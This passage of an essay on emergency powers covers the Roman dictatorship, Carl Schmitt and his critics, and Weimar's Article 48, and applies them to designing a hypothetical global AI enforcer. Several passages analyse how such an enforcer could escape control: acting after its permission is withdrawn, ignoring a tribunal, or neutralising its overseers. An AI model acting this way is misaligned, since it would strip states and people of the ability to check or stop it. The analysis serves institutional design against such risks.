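Devereaux gives a more practical explanation, that a dictator lacked the means to take over. His soldiers were citizens called up for a campaign, and he rarely commanded them long enough to win their loyalty against the rest of the state. He would have had to persuade them to abolish their own voting assemblies. If he had announced he was staying on, the other officials would have stopped cooperating and the tribunes could have obstructed him. He also had little to gain, since a quick success and an early resignation brought more prestige than a few extra months in charge.

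Both rules and customs kept the Roman dictatorship within limits. The rules kept other officials in place and the dictator's command short, and by custom everyone knew when a dictator had stayed too long. Machiavelli came close to saying this when he listed the "noncorrupt Roman people", along with the short term and limited authority, as a reason no dictator did harm. He therefore put less weight on formal rules than some of his admirers do.

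The record may also be less impressive than it looks. It counts men appointed to hold an election, who had little chance to become tyrants, the same as wartime commanders. Jeffrey Easton (2010), in *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship*, argues that even the early military dictators were mostly extra commanders with the same powers as a consul. Rome had 17 dictatorships during a 23-year war against the Samnites, a people of central Italy, and he finds that none of those dictators outranked the sitting consuls. He thinks later Romans imagined the early dictators as absolute rulers because they had Sulla in mind. But Polybius described the dictator as an independent commander decades before Sulla took the title, which is a problem for this theory.

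Even with a clean record, dictators may have hurt people. According to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1926), early modern writers regarded the office as a weapon of the aristocracy against the common people. Wilson gives a milder picture, in which dictators often arbitrated civil conflicts and punished the leaders of a revolt but not their followers. The evidence for either view is poor, because Livy, the main source, wrote long after the events and wanted to give his readers examples of good and bad character.

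### Why Rome stopped naming dictators

After Rome defeated Carthage in 202 BC, its wars moved to places such as Spain, Greece and Africa, where a defeat no longer threatened Rome. The Senate sent proconsuls, commanders with a consul's powers in an assigned province, and it could send several at once. Consuls also spent more of their year in Rome, so nobody needed a dictator to hold elections. Bellomo adds that the nobles had come to prefer governing together through the Senate and disliked trusting one man with so much power.

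The emergencies continued. Díaz Fernández (2023), in another review of Wilson's book, points out that the Senate relied on ordinary commanders in the 70s BC, when the escaped gladiator Spartacus led a slave revolt that threatened Rome. Machiavelli mentions another substitute, a decree ordering the consul to see that the republic came to no harm. This was quicker than naming a dictator, but it gave the extra power to a sitting consul, who no longer had to hand the crisis over to another man.

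Proconsuls were the more dangerous replacement. Van den Berge notes that a proconsul in his own province was almost as free as a dictator, because he had no equal colleague to veto him. He was also far from Rome and might stay for years. The Romans had stopped naming dictators, but in effect they were giving similar power to more men for much longer.

Long commands made soldiers more loyal to their generals. Gaius Marius held command without a break from 107 to 100 BC. Sulla had led troops for three years running when, in 88, his enemies beat up voters and then took away his next command. He marched his army on Rome, led it in the East until 83, and brought it back for a civil war. By then his soldiers had served him for more than five years, and they knew that if he lost, their service might count as a crime. Devereaux thinks the length of the commands explains much more of this loyalty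 than the rise of professional soldiers, which historians often blame. Machiavelli similarly blamed Rome's loss of freedom on "length of command" and not on the title of dictator.

### What Sulla and Caesar removed

In 82 BC one consul was dead and the other had fled. The Senate, under Sulla's control, chose a temporary official whose only proper job was to hold elections for new consuls. Sulla had him propose a law making Sulla dictator instead. Sulla's troops were killing thousands of his opponents at the time, so the voters understood what he expected of them. Caesar used the same method in 49 BC, when a friendly official proposed the law. Between them they removed nearly every limit on the old office:

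| Limit | Earlier dictators | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Senate advised and a consul chose | A law that voters passed under threat | A law that an ally proposed |
| Task | One specific job | Reforming the constitution | The same, by 44 BC at the latest |
| End | When the job was done, by tradition within six months | No date | Repeated renewals, then no date |
| Lawmaking | Only with an assembly's approval | By his own decree | By his own decree |
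| Tribunes | Outside the dictator's power | Could not block him | Faced threats of violence |

The limits failed mainly because the dictator's task changed. A dictator appointed to win a war has clearly finished when the war is over, but one appointed to reform the constitution can always find more to reform. Schmitt later built a theory on this difference, distinguishing commissarial dictatorship, which protects an existing constitution, from sovereign dictatorship, which makes a new one.

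Historians disagree about whether Sulla or Caesar did more damage to the dictatorship. Wilson is relatively kind to Sulla, noting that he resigned once he thought his work was complete and arguing that he ordered his notorious killings as a general, not as dictator. Díaz Fernández agrees that Caesar was mainly responsible for breaking the trust the office depended on. Devereaux is harsher on Sulla. He regards Sulla's dictatorship as a new office with an old name, and thinks Sulla was foolish to expect that nobody would copy it.

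Sulla also made the problem with armies worse by requiring consuls to stay in Italy, which left the Senate dependent on a few generals with long special commands. One of these generals, Caesar, led an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC and then turned it against the republic. In February 44 BC he became dictator *perpetuo*, usually translated as "for life". Wilson thinks it meant "without interruption" and that Caesar could still have resigned. A group of senators killed him a month later.

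Mark Antony then passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and set the death penalty for anyone who accepted the post, but this didn't save the republic. Caesar's heir Augustus turned down the dictatorship in 22 BC because he had already found other ways to hold absolute power. As Machiavelli put it, "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". Sulla and Caesar had each taken Rome with an army before becoming dictator.

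### What a global enforcer could copy

In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, the American law professors Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin single out two Roman safeguards. The Romans limited the dictator's time in office, and they did not let the dictator declare the emergency. In the United States, by contrast, the president usually announces the crisis and asks Congress for new powers, which Congress rarely repeals.

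The founders of a global enforcer could copy the separation by having a council of states, rather than the enforcer, declare each emergency. But the Roman version required a Senate meeting and at least one night, which is too long for some threats. It worked partly because senators could judge a crisis for themselves. Many had commanded armies, and they could learn that Hannibal was in Italy without relying on the future dictator. A council faced with an engineered virus might have only data from the enforcer's sensors, so it would need its own inspectors and laboratories.

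The consul could also choose among candidates. Roughly 70 men shared the early dictatorships, so none of them could build up much power through the office, and a consul who distrusted one general could name another. A council with a single enforcer could only decide whether to use it. Several rival systems would give the council a choice, but Neyman's watchman is meant to prevent rivals.

A specific task is easier to copy. The council could authorise the enforcer to close one laboratory for a week, instead of giving it standing permission to do whatever stops bioweapons. An AI system might keep to such a task as carefully as Buteo did when he refused to expel senators. But the Romans sometimes gave a dictator a second task in addition to his first, and an enforcer could ask for another task whenever it identified a new threat.

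A fixed end would be much harder to reproduce in a global enforcer. When Cincinnatus resigned, his army went home. An enforcer would keep its weapons and surveillance after each emergency, because the next one might begin at any time. If the council withdrew the enforcer's permission to act, the enforcer would still be able to act. By Machiavelli's standard, this would be the most dangerous kind of command, since it would never end. States could instead hold the weapons themselves and lend them out for each emergency, but that would slow the response, and a state that sympathised with the aggressor could refuse.

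The reward for resigning might disappear too, because honour, like the public censure Hamilton relied on, motivates only those who care about their reputations. Romans could also judge a former consul's good faith from decades of public life, but a new AI system would have no comparable record.

The enforcer's founders could easily keep other authorities in place during an emergency, as the Romans did. But the tribunes could obstruct a dictator partly because his soldiers were citizens who might side with the tribunes, and an enforcer with automated weapons would have no such soldiers.

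## Can law say in advance what an emergency is and who decides?

The Roman Senate judged whether a crisis called for a dictator, and it seems to have managed without a legal definition of a crisis. Countries that signed up to a global enforcer would probably want a more exact standard, because the enforcer might act against them. Its charter could list the emergencies that allow it to act and name the body that decides whether one has begun.

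Carl Schmitt thought no list of emergencies written in advance could work. He made his case in Germany in the early 1920s, and people who want to keep emergency powers under law are still answering it.

### Schmitt's argument

In *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt traced the office of dictator from Rome to his own day. He defined dictatorship as state power freed from legal restrictions to end an abnormal situation, such as a war or a rebellion. A commissarial dictator, who protects the existing order, gets his mandate from the constitution. A sovereign dictator, who makes a new order, rules without legal limits until that order is in force. Schmitt's example of a sovereign dictator was a national assembly that governs after a revolution while it writes a constitution.

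He thought the second kind emerged in the French Revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that the commissioners of earlier kings had acted for a ruler who kept the final decision. The revolutionary governments claimed to act for the French people while ruling them by force, and the people had no procedure for objecting. An AI enforcer that consulted its own model of what humanity wants would be in a similar position, since humanity could not withdraw the commission.

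A year later, in *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt made a more radical argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Legal rules work only in fairly normal conditions. Judges can't settle property disputes in the usual way if a war has burned the land registry and scattered the courts.
2. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, or say what it will take to end it. A constitution can at most name the person who may act.
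3. Someone therefore has to decide that an emergency exists, and the existing rules can't fully determine that decision.
4. Whoever makes this decision, free of anyone else's control, is sovereign, because he can suspend the law that binds everybody else.

The book's first sentence gives the conclusion: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By "exception" Schmitt meant a situation in which normal law is suspended to save the state. His sovereign also decides what to do about the emergency and when normal life has returned.

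Schmitt drew support from the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who argued that if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before suspending a law, the prince and the people would take turns ruling, which he considered absurd. The Roman Republic is a fairly good counterexample, because its Senate, consuls and dictators passed power back and forth for about three centuries and the state survived.

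Schmitt's later career makes many readers rightly suspicious of his argument. He advised the governments that ruled Germany by emergency decree from 1930, as Scheuerman (2000) notes, and sided with the Nazis after Hitler took power in 1933. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He lost his position in 1936, after academic rivals attacked him as a turncoat, but he never repented. Scholars disagree about whether his theory led him to Nazism or he was mainly an opportunist. Either way, his argument could still be right, and its steps have to be judged one at a time.

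### How much the argument covers

In *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), the law professor Anna-Bettina Kaiser shows that Schmitt kept changing his mind. In *Dictatorship* he warned against reading the president's emergency powers broadly, but by 1924 he was telling his fellow law professors to do so.

Kaiser also thinks that *Political Theology* depends on changing the meaning of "state of exception." In Germany at the time, this was an ordinary legal term for the use of Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which let the president take emergency measures and suspend seven listed articles on basic rights. The rest of the law stayed in force. Schmitt used the term for the suspension of the entire legal order. Kaiser says his meaning might fit a country after a nuclear attack, but not the Covid pandemic, when governments restricted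 assembly and movement but left most law in force. Schmitt conceded that not every emergency decree is a true exception.

This matters a great deal for a global enforcer, whose job is mostly prevention. When it closes a suspicious laboratory, the courts are open and the land registry is intact, so it can't use Schmitt's first step as an excuse for ignoring the law. His second step is harder to answer, because the drafters of a charter in 2026 can't describe a weapon that someone will invent in 2050.

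### Rules about who decides

Schmitt's main opponent was the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who thought of the state as simply a legal order. Each rule in that order gets its authority from a higher one, up to a basic norm that lawyers have to presuppose. On this view, an official who declares an emergency is using a power that some rule gave him. Kelsen therefore rejects the fourth step, since the official who decides is still under the law.

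The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this reply using legal norms of competence, which are rules about who may decide something. A charter need not describe every emergency if it specifies who decides the unclear cases. That body's decision can bind everyone even if it is wrong, but final authority over one question does not make anyone sovereign. The US Supreme Court, for example, has final authority over many constitutional questions but does not command an army.

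Schmitt would answer that rules of competence also need normal conditions. But according to the encyclopedia, in many Western democracies nobody could suspend all of the law. These countries may be badly prepared for an extreme disaster, but they still have legal orders, so a legal order can exist without Schmitt's sovereign.

Schmitt had one strong example. Between 1859 and 1866 the king of Prussia wanted a bigger army, and the elected house of parliament refused to pay for it. The constitution required the king and both houses to agree on a budget, but had no provision for what would happen if they failed to. The jurist Gerhard Anschütz later wrote that public law stops at such a case. Schmitt thought the legal question became interesting at that point, because somebody had to decide and no rule specified who.

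Prussia had no default rule for when a budget failed to pass. Germany's present constitution has such a rule, which lets the government keep meeting its existing obligations until a new budget passes. A clause could therefore deal with a deadlock that had seemed beyond the law, at least once people had seen one happen.

Under Kelsen's approach, everyone can know that an enforcer acted unlawfully when it ignored a tribunal, but that does not make the enforcer stop. Schmitt would focus on this weakness because he tied sovereignty to the ability to suspend the law in practice.

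### Law without a complete list

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, disputes the third step, that the law gives the person deciding little guidance. In *The Constitution of Law*, he uses cases from Britain, Australia and Canada to argue that law is a moral resource as well as a set of specific rules. Even when nobody foresaw the threat, a judge can ask whether the government has given reasons for what it did and whether the people affected had a chance to answer them. Judges can't do this alone, so legislatures and governments have to help design procedures that work under pressure.

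Dyzenhaus also warns about procedures that only look like law. If a judge hears a case but can't really test the government's evidence, the hearing may be worse than none, because it makes an arbitrary act look lawful. A global enforcer could easily produce such hearings if its judges saw only the enforcer's own sensor data.

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), Nomi Claire Lazar argues that emergencies are matters of degree, and compares recognising one to diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. She therefore rejects the first step in Schmitt's argument, his assumption that a situation is either normal, so that the rules apply, or exceptional, so that they don't.

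The main signs of an emergency are urgency and scale. A threat is urgent if it can't wait for normal lawmaking, which may take years, and its scale is the number of people it affects. One man's heart attack is urgent but doesn't concern the state, whereas a power failure that closes every hospital does. A threat can stay urgent for a long time, as cancer does, but the longer it continues, the more time a legislature has to pass proper laws about it. Lazar therefore favours time limits on emergency powers.

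Some cases, such as a snowstorm in Connecticut, will never be clearly emergencies or clearly not. Lazar wants institutions to require more caution when a case is more ambiguous. She also points out that people disagree about the meaning of equality without concluding that a sovereign must settle it. In an emergency, order gains weight against individual rights, but the rights still count and officials must still answer for violating them.

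Lazar and Dyzenhaus both oppose Schmitt, but they disagree about how flexible law can be. As Lazar reads him, Dyzenhaus thinks that law that allows exceptions is no longer really law. Lazar replies that governments limit rights every day to keep order, and that a state that refused to do so in a crisis might lose both rights and order.

Lazar's best evidence that law survives an emergency comes from Hawaii. *What Is the State of Exception?* (2020) describes how the army took over the islands' government and closed the civilian courts after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A military court sentenced a man named Spurlock without a trial to five years' hard labour over a scuffle. When he appealed to the Supreme Court, the army released him, and it did the same with other prisoners, apparently to avoid a ruling. The Court eventually held that martial law had not given the commanders unlimited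 authority.

This shows that the law still applied in Hawaii, as Lazar says. But it helped the people living there less, because martial law ended in 1944 and the ruling didn't come until 1946.

Lazar also claims in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* that no state is ever wholly subject to one person's will, even under the most extreme emergency powers. This is probably true of every state so far, but an enforcer without soldiers or officials could come closer to Schmitt's sovereign than any human ruler has.

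### Splitting the decision

Another reply is that someone must decide, but one person need not decide everything. Schmitt gave a single sovereign the power to declare the emergency, choose the measures and announce the return to normal. A constitution can give these jobs to separate bodies. The political theorist Andreas Kalyvas describes the Roman dictatorship as an attempt to bring the exception under law in roughly this way.

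Schmitt wrote in *Political Theology* that if mutual controls, time limits or a list of powers could confine emergency measures, the question of sovereignty would become less significant but would not disappear. Making that question less significant would be a considerable success for someone designing a global enforcer.

The separate bodies must also be independent of one another. Weimar's parliament could cancel the president's emergency measures, but the president could dissolve the parliament. And someone has to settle disputes between the bodies, such as when a council says an emergency is over and the enforcer disagrees. Schmitt would say that whoever wins this dispute was sovereign all along. A default rule that ends the enforcer's powers unless the council renews them would settle the legal question in advance, but it wouldn't guarantee that the enforcer complies.

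### Politics as a substitute for law

Some writers largely accept Schmitt's view of law but reject the conclusions he drew from it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little to control a modern president in a crisis, so they usually give him the power he wants or defer to his judgment. *Permanent Emergency*, an article on constitutional design, offers some support for this. It finds that American controls on emergencies have decayed to the point where presidents routinely renew emergencies and judges defer to them.

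Posner and Vermeule nevertheless believe that politics and public opinion constrain presidents. A president wants votes for himself or his party, and he needs other people's cooperation to get much done. If people distrust him, they withhold both. So he has reason to show good faith, for example by appointing members of the other party or by acting only when other countries agree. Posner and Vermeule can accept most of Schmitt's first three steps and still deny that a ruler whom the law barely controls is free of all control.

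Public opinion protects some people much better than others, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Schmitt's sovereign needs support from a large and powerful group, and in a divided society that means taking one side and suppressing the other. Voters may reelect a president who detains members of an unpopular minority but not one who imposes a curfew on everyone.

This kind of constraint is even weaker at world level. In the same collection, the law professor Mattias Kumm describes the years from 1989 to about 2014 as a period of American hegemony, in which only the United States had a military with global reach and used it as a last resort to uphold the international order. American voters could punish a president for a badly chosen war, but people in the country where he fought it could not. A global enforcer would lack even a home electorate that could punish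 it for such a war.

Lazar stresses how much ordinary people do to check emergency powers in a democracy. Journalists used a freedom of information request to get the names of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the American military prison in Cuba. Officials quarantined Kaci Hickox, a nurse, after she treated Ebola patients in West Africa, and she went to court and won. Both the journalists and Hickox had a law to invoke and a court to enforce it, but Lazar thinks such checks last only while the public cares about the rule of law. The founders of a global enforcer could write a right to information into its charter and set up a court to hear complaints. But they could not easily create a world public to watch the enforcer, since most people follow national news and may not notice when it wrongs a small country far away.

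If the enforcer needed something from governments, such as permission to inspect laboratories or a supply of chips, they would have more influence over it than individuals would. But a few countries would have most of this influence. The enforcer would be much more reluctant to offend the United States or China than to offend Paraguay.

### An ambiguous data centre

Suppose the charter forbids anyone to train an AI system "comparable in power" to the enforcer without an audit. Brazil builds a large data centre and says it is for climate modelling and drug design. The centre has enough chips to train a rival system in about six weeks. Brazil lets auditors into most of the site but closes one hall to them, citing military secrets. The enforcer estimates a one-in-five chance that the hall is being used to train a rival.

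Schmitt would ask who can cut off the power and enforce that decision. If the enforcer can, and nobody can overrule it, then it decides what "comparable" means and how narrow its mandate is. He would also doubt that it was acting for humanity, because he regarded talk of humanity as a cover for the interests of powerful states. He would probably see this as one group of countries naming Brazil as its enemy.

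Posner and Vermeule's view also leaves the first decision to the enforcer, but they would look at what the enforcer stands to lose. It might wait if Brazil's neighbours threatened to expel its inspectors, but neighbours who feared Brazil might urge it to act sooner, regardless of what was in the hall.

For Kelsen, the decision belongs to whoever the charter authorises to interpret "emergency". If the charter names a tribunal, the tribunal's ruling binds Brazil and the enforcer even if it is mistaken. An enforcer that cut the power before the tribunal ruled would have broken the law, even if the outcome was good. Dyzenhaus would add that the enforcer must explain how it reached its one-in-five estimate, and that Brazil must be able to challenge the estimate before judges who can examine the evidence, including any that Brazil is willing to show them in private.

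Lazar's test separates the scale of a harm from its urgency, which the word "emergency" combines. The possible harm here is on the largest scale, but six weeks leaves time for a hearing, so the case for skipping one is weak in the first week and much stronger in the fifth. Because the evidence is ambiguous, she would probably favour a cautious first measure, such as limiting the closed hall's electricity while the tribunal considers the case.

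If the jobs are split, a council decides whether there is an emergency, the enforcer carries out the measures, and the tribunal decides when to restore Brazil's electricity. The council might well fail to agree. If the enforcer needs the council's approval to act, Brazil's allies can prolong the debate for six weeks, by which time the training could be finished. If the council's silence counts as approval, the enforcer's allies can prolong the debate until the enforcer is free to close the data centre without a vote.

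## How did Article 48 of the Weimar constitution become a way of governing?

Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, tried to settle questions like these in advance in Article 48 of its 1919 constitution. But from 1930, three chancellors in a row used the article to govern without a parliamentary majority, and in 1933 Adolf Hitler used it to start building a dictatorship.

### How the power worked

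The constitution created an elected parliament, the Reichstag, and a president whom voters chose directly for seven years. The German Historical Museum describes the president as a substitute emperor and a deliberate counterweight to parliament. Under Article 48, he could take the measures necessary to restore public order and safety, with the army's help if needed. He could suspend seven basic rights, which protected personal liberty, the home, private mail, speech, assembly, association and property. He could also send troops against a state government that failed in its constitutional duties.

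*The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, an English translation from German History in Documents and Images, included several checks on this power, but other articles weakened them. The chancellor or another minister had to countersign every order, but the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. The president had to inform the Reichstag without delay, and a simple majority could annul his measures. But Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag, and the election could be held as late as 60 days afterward. He could dissolve it only once for the same reason, but he could do so again if he found a new one. Two-thirds of the Reichstag could ask the voters to remove him, but if the voters refused, he began a new term and the Reichstag faced an election.

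Article 48 also provided for a law to settle the details. The Reichstag never passed one, though it adopted a resolution on the subject in connection with the 1930 budget, according to *Ausnahmezustand*, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index to the Reichstag's minutes. So no statute specified what counted as a threat to public order, or whether the president's "measures" could include laws on taxes and wages, though governments assumed they could.

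Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, used Article 48 often. Stibbe (2024), in *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years*, counts 50 uses in 1919, some of them under an earlier provisional law, and 70 more by the end of 1923. Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on Hitler's Enabling Act, counts 136 decrees over the same years. Ebert faced coup attempts, communist uprisings and hyperinflation. Each time, he gave the powers back after a short period, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*.

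But his record included some harm. Leipzig spent most of a year under successive states of siege. In late 1923 the army removed left-wing governments in Saxony and Thuringia, while Bavaria's right-wing government, which was also defying Berlin, stayed in office. Morsey thinks these years accustomed Germans to seeing parliament pushed aside or stepping aside voluntarily.

The Reichstag sometimes delegated lawmaking power to the cabinet, but with limits. It passed two enabling acts in 1923, one in October and one in December, that let the cabinet issue economic decrees. Each act needed a two-thirds majority, expired within months, and could be repealed by the Reichstag at any time. The October act also lapsed if the parties in government changed, so it ended after about three weeks, when the Social Democrats left the cabinet. Under the December act, the cabinet had to consult a committee of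 15 deputies before issuing a decree.

Stibbe argues that lending power to the cabinet, as the Reichstag did in the 1923 acts, can strengthen a parliament. He considers emergency powers that need no prior consent much more dangerous, because the executive can nullify a hostile vote by dissolving parliament. If the Reichstag did nothing, the cabinet's powers under the 1923 acts ended, whereas a decree under Article 48 stayed in force. Even so, some effects of the acts were permanent. The cabinet used the December act to suspend the eight-hour working day "temporarily", and nobody reversed the decision.

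### July 1930

In March 1930 a coalition under a Social Democratic chancellor collapsed. President Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal in office since 1925, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party to lead a minority government. According to *The Brüning Cabinet (March 30, 1930)* from German History in Documents and Images, Brüning announced at the outset that he would use Article 48 if the Reichstag did not support his policies.

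He soon did. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930*, a chronology, gives the sequence:

1. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected a bill to cover the budget deficit and raise taxes, by 256 votes to 193. The government decided to put a modified version into force by presidential decree.
2. On 18 July the Social Democrats moved to annul the decree, and the Reichstag agreed by 236 votes to 221.
3. Brüning immediately had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag, and then issued the measures again as a new decree, with further changes.

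No president had previously decreed a bill that the Reichstag had voted down. The deputies used their veto as the constitution allowed, but the taxes took effect anyway and the deputies lost their seats.

The September election made matters much worse. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, and the Communists from 54 to 77. Both parties wanted to abolish the republic, and both soon moved to repeal the new decree, as did the conservative nationalists.

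The Social Democrats now had to choose between a policy they disliked and another election that might help Hitler. In December Brüning issued a large package of austerity decrees. New Zealand's *Wanganui Chronicle* reported in *Crisis in Germany* (1930) that Hindenburg and Brüning were relying on the parties' fear of the "Hitlerites". The Social Democrats did vote against repeal on 6 December because, as Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* explains, repeal could have brought another dissolution. In return they won concessions, such as an exemption from health insurance contributions for the unemployed.

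From then on the veto existed mostly on paper. The Reichstag also met less and less often:

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Ordinary laws | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

These numbers understate the change because one decree could cover as much as many laws. The December 1930 package covered 26 laws, according to the *Wanganui Chronicle*. Another decree, described in Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1931*, cut wages by 9 per cent, lowered prices and interest rates, and banned political uniforms.

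A global enforcer could weaken its reviewers in the same way without the formal power to dissolve them. Suppose a council of states could annul the enforcer's decisions, but everyone expected the enforcer's main backers to withdraw from the treaty if the council did so. A council that feared war would tolerate many bad decisions to keep the enforcer running. Asking what would happen to the reviewers after they used a veto helps show whether the veto is real.

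Governing by decree also made the chancellor dependent on the president. According to bpb's *Weimarer Republik* (2021), a history from Germany's federal agency for civic education, Chancellor Brüning wanted to cut aid to indebted landowners in the east. President Hindenburg, who owned an estate there, declared that he would not sign another emergency decree, and Brüning resigned on 30 May 1932. The requirement that the chancellor countersign decrees was supposed to let him restrain the president, but a chancellor without a majority had little leverage because he needed the president's decrees to govern.

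His successor, Franz von Papen, had even less support, and the president dissolved the Reichstag twice in about three months. In the order of September 1932, the president openly said he was acting because the Reichstag might demand the repeal of an emergency decree, so he was now dissolving parliament to stop it from using its veto.

### The takeover of Prussia

Papen also used Article 48 against Prussia, which had about two-thirds of Germany's land and people. Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, had led Prussia for most of the time since 1920, and its police force of about 50,000 was one of the republic's main supports. Braun lost his majority in April 1932 but stayed on as caretaker, because the Nazis and Communists together could block any new government.

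In June Papen's government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force. On 17 July about 7,000 SA men marched through Altona, a Prussian city next to Hamburg, and the march ended in deadly street fighting. Papen's government had helped to cause the violence by lifting the ban, but it treated the violence as an emergency and used it as a pretext to take over Prussia. Three days after the march, Hindenburg removed Braun's government by decree and put Papen in charge of the state.

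Prussia challenged the takeover in the Staatsgerichtshof, the court for constitutional disputes. The court declined to suspend the takeover while it considered the case, and ruled on 25 October. It found that Prussia had not violated its duties to the national government, but that the unrest justified putting a commissioner temporarily in charge of the state's administration. Papen therefore kept control of the police and the civil service. Braun's ministers retained their titles and the right to represent Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament. Schmitt helped argue the national government's case.

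The ruling gave Prussia a partial legal victory but almost no practical benefit. By then, three months had passed and Papen had already replaced many senior officials. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over a Prussian police force that the Social Democrats no longer controlled.

### From the fire to the Enabling Act

Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again on 1 February. On 27 February someone set fire to the Reichstag building, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48, with no end date, and no parliament was sitting to annul it. Morsey writes that the decree created a permanent state of emergency and remained the real constitution of the Third Reich.

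The government then asked parliament for broader powers through the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet pass laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act therefore needed two-thirds of the votes. The government excluded all 81 Communist deputies. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 94 attended and voted against the act, while the others were already in custody or exile. The Nazis also changed the Reichstag's rules so that absent deputies could count as present, but they turned out not to need the change.

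Hitler's government needed the Centre Party's votes to pass the Enabling Act. Hitler made the party's leaders several promises, and some of its deputies were reassured by the idea that Hindenburg would keep an eye on him. A few days after the vote, Hindenburg wrote to Brüning that Hitler had agreed to consult the president before using the act, though no law required it. Members of the government had considered giving the president a formal veto but dropped the idea. The informal check lasted at most until Hindenburg died in August 1934, when Hitler took over the presidency as well.

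On paper, the act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the "present" one. The comparable clause in the October 1923 act had mentioned the parties in the cabinet, so the Social Democrats could end that act by leaving. The 1933 act did not mention parties. Schmitt argued in 1933 that the leader essentially defined the "present" government, and another commentator concluded that only the chancellor's resignation would end the act. When Alfred Hugenberg, who led the Nazis' coalition partner, left the cabinet in June, the act remained in force.

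Schmitt had dismissed the enabling acts of 1923 as liberal hypocrisy, according to Stibbe, but he welcomed the Enabling Act of 1933. He pointed out that earlier acts had defined what the government could use its powers for, while this one had no such limit, and he treated it as the product of a successful revolution.

The Enabling Act's end date had little effect either. By 1937 every deputy owed his seat to the Nazis. Hitler's interior minister had drafted a permanent replacement for the act, but Hitler preferred to renew it, partly because of how this would look abroad. The Reichstag agreed unanimously, and in 1939 it extended the act again, until 10 May 1943. As that date approached, an official suggested letting the act lapse, since the public took Hitler's signature for granted and few lawyers still remembered the legal basis for the government's power to make laws. Hitler instead extended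 the powers by his own decree and reserved the option of asking the Reichstag to confirm it later. Morsey's collection lists only seven laws that the Reichstag itself passed after the Enabling Act, including the two renewals.

### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

Historians disagree about how much blame the article deserves, and one view is that it was mainly a tool. A 1993 lecture, *Zerstörung oder Zusammenbruch?* ("Destruction or Collapse?"), quotes the argument that people on the right set out in 1929 and 1930 to strip parliament of its power and shut out the Social Democrats, before the coalition had failed and before the Nazis had a mass following. Brüning formed his cabinet in just two days, which fits this account. Without Article 48, people with that aim might have found another route.

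Another view is that the parties could not govern. After the July 1932 election, the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of seats but would never have formed a government together, so somebody had to run the country by other means. USHMM takes a middle position, saying that Article 48 did not bring down the republic by itself but drastically weakened a system already under great strain and got Germans used to rule by decree.

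The defence that nobody could find a majority is much more convincing for 1932 than for 1930. Brüning lost the vote of 18 July 1930 by 15 and would have won if eight deputies had changed sides. Without the power to issue decrees and dissolve the Reichstag, he would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats or resign. The Reichstag had been elected in 1928 for four years, so the Nazis might have had only 12 seats until 1932. Article 48, together with Article 25, probably did real damage by making compromise less necessary and bringing on an election during a depression.

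Prussia is a rough comparison, because it went through the same depression but had no president, and its parliament chose its premier. Braun's coalition held together until 1932, while national governments changed repeatedly. But it eventually lost its majority too, which suggests that different rules would have given the republic more time without making it safe. And in 1933 Hitler relied on arrests and street violence as well as decrees.

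### What West Germany changed

The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, had lived through all this, and they made the president largely ceremonial, with no equivalent of Article 48. The Bundestag, the new parliament, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties united only by their opposition to a government can't bring it down. A chancellor who loses a vote of confidence can ask the president to dissolve the Bundestag, but the Bundestag can prevent this by electing a new chancellor first.

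Under the Basic Law, a government's urgent bill that fails can still become law if the president, the government and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, all agree. This procedure is available for only six months, and only once under the same chancellor. Germany has never used it.

West Germany added rules for war to its constitution in 1968. The Bundestag declares a "state of defence" by a two-thirds majority, with the Bundesrat's consent. If the Bundestag can't meet in time, a committee of 48 members from the two chambers takes its place. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during the state of defence, the Constitutional Court must keep working, and the two chambers can end the emergency at any time. France's 1958 constitution kept strong emergency powers for the president, but it too forbids him to dissolve the National Assembly while he is using them.

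The German drafters also provided for a fast response. If an armed attack begins and neither the Bundestag nor the committee can decide at once, the law treats the state of defence as having begun with the attack. This would be an attractive model for a global enforcer, since it allows an instant response without letting the enforcer declare the emergency. However, it only works if everyone can recognise the trigger. Tanks crossing a border would probably qualify, but somebody would have to decide whether an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases was an attack.

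These rules look much better than Weimar's, but the evidence that they work is limited because Germany has never declared a state of defence. West Germany also had a growing economy and no large party that wanted to abolish democracy. Article 48 might have done little harm in such a country.

### How typical was Weimar?

Weimar is famous because it ended so badly, which makes it a poor guide to how emergencies usually end. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, two economists who study emergency law, report that about nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. Most countries with these provisions have not become dictatorships by using them.

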